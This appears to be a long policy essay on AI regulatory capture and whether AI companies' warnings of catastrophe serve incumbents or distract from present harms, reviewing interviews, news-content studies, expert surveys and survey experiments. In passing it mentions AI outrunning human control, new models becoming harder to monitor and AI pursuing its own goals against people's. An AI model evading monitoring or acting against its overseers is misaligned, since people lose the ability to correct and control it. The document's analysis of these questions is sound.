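But the same conditions also help a company that wants weaker rules. A company can use its greater knowledge to persuade a regulator that no test is necessary, as well as to design one that its rivals will fail. Metcalf's paper gives good reasons to think that AI policy is easy to capture, but not that capture will usually take the form of excessive safety rules. The injustices are also predictions, not harms that safety laws have already caused. *Law Proofing the Future* itself says that the danger of capture doesn't make all regulation futile or malign.

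### What the policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank staff from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers didn't approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

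| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives make their case at meetings, dinners and hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies release favourable information and withhold the rest |
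| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people whose expertise or success they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists, who then influence officials or the public |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies give money or favours to politicians |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of bodies that set standards |

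Agenda-setting often meant telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China, an argument the administration has since adopted. Companies could also set the agenda more subtly, for example by hosting a workshop on which harms from AI deserve attention, or by turning a political question into a technical one that their own engineers can answer best.

Companies can also set the agenda with their own safety policies. One think-tank executive said that announcements like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. The 2026 Accord could have the same effect, because if Congress turned it into law, lawmakers would start from controls the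 companies had already accepted.

Academic capture can happen even when every researcher is honest and independent. Companies can fund researchers who already agree with them, or share computing power that universities can't afford. The views the companies favour would then get more money and attention than others.

The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Donations came up in only four interviews, but one large donation could influence policy more than many dinners. Seeing a list may also have prompted the experts to name familiar channels. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose the experts at random. They also studied only harmful influence, so their results can't show how often companies improve a policy.

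Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, but they worried about how much influence the industry had and what it might lead to. They also disagreed about what regulation was for, naming 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Such disagreement makes capture hard to identify, because people who want different things from a policy will disagree about whether industry has corrupted it.

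Some of the answers are out of date. One expert thought AI companies weren't trying to use regulation against competitors, since their products weren't yet a commercial success. This was reasonable in early 2024, but not in 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist's argument about the cost of training still holds.

Private auditors have also become more important since 2024. Both the Accord and Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators rely on outsiders to check what companies do. R Street wants to go further and leave much of AI governance to competing private organisations, partly because it thinks they would be harder to capture. But Wei and colleagues warn that auditors may depend on the companies they assess or have bad incentives. Auditors also attend the same events as people from the industry. An auditor who needs a company's approval for its next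 contract has a reason to be lenient, even if no government official is involved.

### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map how AI companies influence regulation. They identified 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, avoiding or breaking the law, and shaping public knowledge and debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles from two sources.

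Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared on a private forum, a collection deliberately made up of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Google News searches on AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The searches covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU AI Act, and returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles, because Reuters had scored best in an analysis of news quality. They then filtered the articles by title, which left 181, and sampled 75 of those.

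Two researchers read each article and separately recorded the mechanisms they found. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list, dropping cases where one of them still thought the evidence was insufficient. The low initial agreement suggests that another team might have produced a different list, although discussion can correct mistakes.

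The final list contained 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The researchers found no capture mechanism in 11 of the Reuters articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The total therefore depends partly on how many articles came from a collection about capture.

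Some of the 27 mechanisms would also fail a stricter test of capture. One is disregarding existing laws, such as those on privacy or copyright, since a company can break a law without influencing what it requires or how the government enforces it. But lawbreaking can lead to capture if regulators get used to it. One of Wei's interviewees said that with each year old rules go unenforced online, the lack of protection seems more normal.

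Almost half of the articles contained an argument that Birhane and colleagues thought companies or officials were using to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). All 11 recurring arguments favoured fewer, later, looser or voluntary rules, or more use of AI. None was that AI is so dangerous that only a few trusted companies should build it. This pattern fits corrosive capture much better than entry-barrier capture. But the latest articles date from March 2025, well before the companies' warnings of 2026.

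If Reuters reports that an executive met a minister and that the government later softened a rule, readers still don't know whether the meeting led to the change. The most successful private lobbying may never reach the news, while public speeches are easy to report, which could help explain why attempts to shape public debate were so common in the sample. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the earlier periods to three in early 2025, but this could reflect changes in what journalists covered as well as in what companies did.

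Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The public summary from the AI Accountability Lab, where several of them work, is similarly careful and describes the 249 cases as "fitting capture patterns". But the paper also concludes that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. That may be right, but counting capture mechanisms in news stories can't establish it.

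Internal documents can provide better evidence. Birhane and colleagues cite records that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained about lobbying on European technology rules. Researchers can use records like these to check a company's requests against an earlier draft of a law and the final version. If the law changed to match a request, it is much more likely that the company influenced it, and researchers can ask whether the change left the public worse off.

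## The claim that warnings of danger serve incumbents

Lobbying records can show what a company asked for in private. Many critics of AI companies point instead to something everyone can see, which is that the people who run these companies keep saying in public that AI could be catastrophic. Set out in full, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Incumbents warn that AI is dangerous.
2. The warnings shape policy or investment.
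3. The resulting policy or investment favours incumbents.
4. So the warnings are a strategy, or people should discount them.

Step 1 is easy to confirm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and Musk calling AI a "fundamental risk" to civilisation's existence. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about effects, which people can check against draft laws, investment figures and market shares. Step 4 doesn't follow from the others, since a roofer who gets more work by warning of a storm hasn't necessarily made the storm up.

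The effects version of the claim stops at step 3. For example, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". That could be true even if everyone who spread the fear was honest. The motives version adds that companies issue the warnings to get these results.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the version about companies' motives and describes three forms of it. In one, the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. In another, they distract people from harms that AI is already doing. In the most popular, they lead to regulatory capture, because the government decides that only a few big companies can be trusted with something so dangerous.

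### Bootleggers and Baptists

R Street's argument about AI safety rules borrows a theory that Bruce Yandle published in 1983. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal competition one day a week. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

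The bootleggers' support for Sunday closing doesn't show that alcohol is harmless, nor does the Baptists' sincerity show that the law is good. The bootleggers' self-interest is clear because they would support closing the shops but not sending more police to look for illegal stills.

AI proposals can be tested the same way. A self-interested incumbent would want a licence that it was sure to get and its rivals might not. It would have less reason to want a regulator that could block its own best model. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would give the government that power, which is some evidence of sincerity, though a company might ask for hard tests because it expects to pass them and its rivals to fail.

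The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in 2023 and cast chief executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers. But Yandle's theory has two separate groups, and the head of an AI company could belong to both. He or she could sincerely worry about AI and also own a large part of a company that would profit from the rules.

### The critics' best evidence

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licences. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading model, two months earlier, so licensing would have arrived when OpenAI had the most to protect. Altman wanted less capable models exempted, which would have spared most start-ups but still covered any company close enough to OpenAI to be a serious rival. The proposal is therefore equally consistent with sincere worry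 about the most powerful models and with a plan to hold back competitors. Congress never created the agency, so this example supports step 1 and perhaps a motive, but not steps 2 and 3.

Anthropic's warnings look suspicious because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that AI could outrun human control. His essay is stronger evidence for this suspicion than the warning in the company's leaked prospectus, because a prospectus has to disclose risks, while nobody required him to write the essay. But the essay asks for slower progress, which could delay the products that investors are paying for, so it would be an odd way to excite them.

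The advertising theory also implies that company leaders exaggerate what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI researchers and professional forecasters had expected too little. Company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities, not of disasters, so this doesn't show that the leaders are right about the danger, but it does make it harder to dismiss their warnings as the usual sales talk.

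The call for a slowdown also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported that month. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers could lose from such an agreement even without new regulation. If four companies each promise to improve their chatbots more slowly, none has to fear losing subscribers to a better one, and all four can spend less on research while charging the same price.

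A lawsuit is only an accusation, and similar public statements by several executives do not amount to an agreement. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The request shows that Amodei knew coordination might be illegal, but people running a secret cartel don't usually ask the authorities for permission. The subscribers do have a point about effects, since an agreed limit on the speed of AI development could keep today's leaders ahead by preventing other companies covered by it from overtaking them. But it would help a rival outside the agreement, which could use the time to catch up.

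China's government made a similar complaint about the United States. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing called the proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". On this view, the incumbent is a country, and talk of danger helps it stay ahead. But Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend because he thought it would let China catch up. He and the Chinese government can both be right about who would gain only if they have different slowdowns in mind. A slowdown that bound only American companies would help China, but one that came with tighter limits on selling chips to China might not. China is also behind, so it has its own reasons to object to anything that might keep it there.

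John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar he had been leaning towards thinking the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative", but then decided it almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going. If he is right, even a cynical warning may have little effect on policy, and the critics' argument fails at step 2.

### Are independent experts as worried?

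Alexander makes three arguments in reply. The first is that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them. His main evidence is a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and that 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

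The survey is the 2024 round of a series that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents and that they had published at top AI venues. The results are consistent with the previous round, held in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers in that round, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

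People who already worry about AI might be more willing to fill in such a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that this biased the 2023 round towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that it had much effect. The project invited about 20,000 researchers and offered to pay them. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only 15% took part, but 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

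The best check is to look at people who had given little or very little thought to what smarter-than-human machines would do to society, since they are unlikely to be campaigners. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone.

The researchers surveyed may not be very good judges of the danger either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Answers also change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, the opposite of the bias Scientific American feared. The survey is therefore better evidence that people outside the companies are worried than that their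 worry is correct.

AI Impacts reports that in 2023, researchers in industry and in academia both gave the danger a median probability of at least 5%, though the two groups' answers were not necessarily equal. Amodei's 10–25% is well above the typical researcher's 5% but closer to the average of 16.2%, which a minority of very worried researchers pulls up. "Just as concerned" is therefore too strong if it means that the typical academic agrees with Amodei. But this difference in degree isn't enough to support the critics' claim, because independent researchers don't put the probability close to zero, as they should if companies had invented the danger.

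Researchers were concerned about AI's dangers before the leading companies had much to protect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. OpenAI was then a new nonprofit and Anthropic didn't exist. In the same year, 47% of researchers wanted safety to have more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the share at 68% in a later survey, and Alexander reports a further rise to 72%. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

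Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, of whom only nine worked at leading AI companies and 102 at universities. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes before 2030, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. They had little financial reason to help the companies, but nearly all of them work on AI risk, and people rarely choose to work on a danger they consider imaginary. In Kestin and Soares, people who had chosen to attend the Harvard talk put the risk at 50.5% on average before it began, about three times the researchers' figure. That gap gives an idea of how much selection can matter, though the wording and date of the question also differed.

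### Money and friends

Alexander also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began campaigning against the dangers of AI in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had to leave Google first. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation thread, partly reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press.

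These people had no financial reason to repeat the companies' message, and some lost a great deal by speaking. But many of them learned to think about AI from one another. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Christiano and Amodei once made up OpenAI's entire safety team. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote *AI 2027* together. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

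A commenter on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) acknowledged "our all-too-close ties to the AI industry" in response to Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*. Outsiders are harsher. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who study AI's present harms see the people worried about extinction as a cloistered group from similar elite backgrounds, with conflicts of interest. The article treats this view as one side of a caricature and points out that both groups support many of the same policies.

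If one person persuades nine friends of something, the agreement of all ten is about as much evidence as that one person's opinion. This is a good reason not to count resignations as independent judgments, but it is a much weaker objection to the survey. Even in 2023, only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so at least nine in ten were probably not part of the safety community, though they could still have picked up the idea from the news.

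### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander also replies that company leaders were worried about the danger before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a long debate about how to handle the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO.

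This looks a lot like the plan that Amodei published nine years later, so Anthropic's share sale can't be what gave him the idea. But Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking at the meeting how the plan would help the company raise money and win.

Altman's record is shorter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he wrote that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, without caring about them either way. He published it in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. He may already have been thinking about starting a lab, so this is weaker evidence than Amodei's. Still, hoping to profit from AI regulation would have been a strange reason to write it, because there was almost no AI industry to regulate.

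The early statements are good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but they don't show whether he profits. They are also consistent with a selection process that nobody planned. Suppose that 100 people were worried about superintelligence in 2013. Some concluded that nobody should build it, and went to work for small nonprofits. Others concluded that careful people should build it before careless people did, and only this second group could attract billions of dollars from investors. Thirteen years later, without anyone having to lie, the heads of AI companies would all hold sincere beliefs that happened to justify their companies, because investors had funded the people who held them.

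In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related argument against a different essay by Alexander. He compares two plans for AI. In the first, which is openly domineering, America builds powerful AI first and stays on top. In the second, which Alexander wants to keep possible, the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before releasing it. Vitalik thinks the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing" because the people in front should accelerate under both, even though the second sounds much wiser.

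That goes a bit too far, since a company that uses its lead for safety work is different from one that uses it for domination. But until the lead is won, other people can't tell which the company will do, and both plans serve the incumbent.

### Would the plot pay?

The third part of Alexander's reply is that these plots, if they were real, "would be incredibly dumb". This is a good argument, because a company that wants protection from competitors can ask for it in the name of consumer rights or national security, as companies have long done, without telling customers that its product might kill them. By autumn 2026 the warnings had brought the AI companies a lawsuit, a rebuke from Beijing and a vice president's suspicion that they were a trick, but no federal licensing system. The Accord gave the companies no legal protection against new rivals.

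It would be useful to know how investors reacted to the warnings, but this is hard to measure. Economists usually compare a company's share price just after an announcement with the rest of the market. Shares in AI companies should have risen if investors took Amodei's essay as an advertisement for powerful AI, and fallen if they expected a slowdown. But Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and Amodei published on a Saturday. By the time American markets opened on Monday, Musk had agreed with him, the leader of the House Democrats had called for action and Trump had ruled out a slowdown, so a change in prices that morning could have been a response to any of these events.

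The other evidence is weak. In early November Digital Journal, the site that carried Sandle's article, ran the headline "Tech firms suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears". That counts against the idea that public alarm helps the industry's finances, but investors may have been reacting to the election rather than to a chief executive's warning. Even if share prices rose after every warning, that wouldn't reveal the speaker's motive, because true news about powerful technology can also raise share prices.

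Companies also make expensive mistakes all the time, so a strategy can be foolish and still be real. A more modest version of the accusation describes behavior that wouldn't be foolish: executives who honestly worry about several dangers might talk most about the ones whose remedies suit them. Doing so has no downside for them, involves no lies and may not even be conscious. Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that companies made the danger up, but it barely counts against this milder accusation.

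### How much a warning should change your mind

Suppose the critics are right that a company would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous. What should you conclude from the warning? Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Start with the odds that the danger is real, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of the warning if it isn't)

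If you think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the company would warn with 80% probability whether or not the danger is real, its warning multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. The warning is therefore not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 20%.

The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers and the same 20% starting point.

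| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn anyway | 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| A company that is readier to warn about a real danger | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A company that would hide a real danger but advertise a false one | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 11% |
| A researcher who gives up a fortune to speak | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% |

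Critics sometimes argue that AI companies would warn of danger anyway, so the danger probably isn't real. The premise describes the top row, but the conclusion requires the third row, in which companies warn *less* when the danger is real. That is conceivable, since tobacco companies knew that smoking was deadly and denied it for decades. But anyone who thinks AI companies behave like this has to explain why they would keep quiet about a real danger and warn about a false one.

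The bottom row shows why resignations get so much attention, but it probably overstates how strongly they indicate danger. Giving up money is strong evidence that a researcher believes the warning, but it is evidence of danger only to the extent that researchers' beliefs are accurate. Resignations within shared circles may also not be independent. If a second researcher resigned for independent reasons, with the same ratio of 10, the estimate would rise from 71% to 96%. If the second researcher was certain to follow the first whatever the facts were, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 71%. Real cases fall between these two extremes.

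### When a speaker's motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but other chemists could check the idea, and benzene is a ring. Likewise, an executive's argument can be sound even if greed motivates it.

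A speaker's motive matters when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet, for example, rests on his judgement and honesty, so it is reasonable to ask what he stands to gain. The same goes for safety tests that only the company can see. Motive matters much less for the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim detected, or for the British government's finding that new models are becoming harder to monitor, because both would be just as worrying if AI executives had said nothing.

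Anyone who discounts claims because of the speaker's motives has to do so on both sides. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that strict rules might hurt. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the story that AI safety is a "psyop" on behalf of big technology companies because they wanted AI to stay unregulated. Johnston accepts that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism. If having an interest were enough to refute someone, almost everyone in the debate would be refuted.

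A speaker's interests deserve the closest attention when the speaker proposes a remedy. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe a company's warning and still seek an independent proposal for addressing the danger.

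People who believe the warnings have the most reason to guard against regulatory capture. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of rules against extinction risk had not thought very much about how regulatory capture could make the risk worse. For example, a law that let the leading companies certify their own models could reassure the public and weaken the case for a stricter one. Such a law would cost someone who thinks AI is harmless a little money, but it would leave someone who thinks AI could kill everyone without the protection it was supposed to provide.

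## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Talk of catastrophe could do damage even if no company profits from it. Many critics think it uses up attention, money and legislative time that would otherwise go to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, exploited workers and surveillance.

Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms only if it takes attention they would otherwise have received. If a parliamentary committee cancels a hearing on biased hiring software to spend four hours on extinction, the talk of extinction is a distraction. If it cancels a hearing on fisheries instead, it spends no less time on bias. It may even spend more time on bias if fear of extinction leads it to hold a whole week of hearings on AI.

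### What the critics say

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, four researchers who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on the website of the DAIR Institute, an AI research group. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. The four said the letter ignored companies' exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, one of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of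 us don't have".

Gebru and her co-authors also argued that describing AI systems as powerful minds makes people hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. Such descriptions could mislead readers even if talk of catastrophe took no attention away from present harms. Hannes Cools made much the same objection to coverage of the Hugging Face break-in.

That June, an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute. The Georgia Tech scholar Milton Mueller applied the complaint to policy in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls such intelligence an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Those are different faults, since a government distracted by extinction fails to pass a privacy law, while one with a distorted view of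 AI might pass that law and also a bad one against technology that doesn't exist.

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms came back within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, argued that the "extinction fantasy" draws attention away from damage AI is already doing.

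How much distraction matters depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. El Louadi thinks that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is near. If the danger is close to zero, time spent on it is wasted, whatever else that time would have gone to. But a danger of 5%, the typical researcher's estimate, might justify diverting some attention. Critics could be right or wrong that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, however likely a catastrophe is.

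### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. They ask three questions about each effect:

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
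|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, because investment could support work on both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and civil society speak too | Their existing power is a likelier cause | It could |
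| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restricting what staff can say | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | It could |

Swoboda and colleagues' best example for the last row is California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the first premise is largely unsupported. They also reject the second, since attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they concede that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from a model's training data, for example, might do nothing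 to prevent extinction, so a team with time for only one project would have to choose between reducing bias and reducing the risk of extinction.

The analysis is useful, but it shows less than it may seem to. A critic needs to show only one of the four effects. Finding no evidence that talk of extinction causes something is also different from finding evidence that it doesn't, and several of the answers rest on one or two examples. The third row is out of date, because by autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies were talking about future risks constantly. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked the DAIR reply. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to look for measurements.

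### What happened when people read about extinction

The best measurements come from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

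One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, and another read five about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines and introductions would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

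If headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should give those harms lower ratings. The table shows how the ratings changed. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses being tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
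|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predict. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted p-value in that experiment implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a big drop is unlikely. The headlines were strong enough to affect people's views, since they raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale.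 People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate two dangers 9 out of 10 each, so the ratings don't measure how legislators would divide their limited time between them. The control group also read nothing about AI, so the changes in the table measure the effect of adding extinction stories to what people already know. Critics are more worried about extinction stories replacing stories about bias over months or years.

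In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments better, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

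### Legislative time

American states have set up committees to study AI and advise on laws. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 committees that had published one and compared the risks mentioned in them with those in research papers, mostly from the field of human-computer interaction.

| Risk | Research papers that mention it | State reports that mention it |
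|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

The critics are right that officials neglect some present harms, notably concentrated power and environmental damage. But a focus on extinction can't explain the neglect in these reports, since none of them discusses AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's.

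One possible explanation is enthusiasm for AI. The committees discussed its benefits in more depth than its risks, and for agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Another is who advised them. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups. People who want officials to pay more attention to workers or the environment might therefore achieve more by seeking more seats on such committees than by asking others to stop talking about extinction.

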